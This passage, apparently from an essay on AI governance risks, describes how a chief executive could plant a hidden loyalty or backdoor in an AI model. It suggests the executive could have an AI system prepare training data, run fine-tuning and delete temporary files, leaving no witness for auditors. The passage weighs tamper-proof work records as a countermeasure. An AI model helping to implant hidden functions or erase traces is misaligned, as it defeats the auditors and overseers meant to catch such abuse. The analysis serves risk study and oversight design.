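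The real chance may be lower still, because a chief executive planting a secret loyalty would choose people who are already loyal to him, and the people most likely to object would never hear about it. Those he chose would share the blame, and possibly the benefits.

AI systems could replace even the few engineers needed to build a hidden function. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, so an executive may soon be able to have an AI system prepare the training examples, run the fine-tuning and delete the temporary files. No engineer would have to agree to the work, and there might be none who could tell an auditor about it later. The system's record of its own work could partly replace a witness's testimony, but only if the company had been required to store it where the executive could not alter it.
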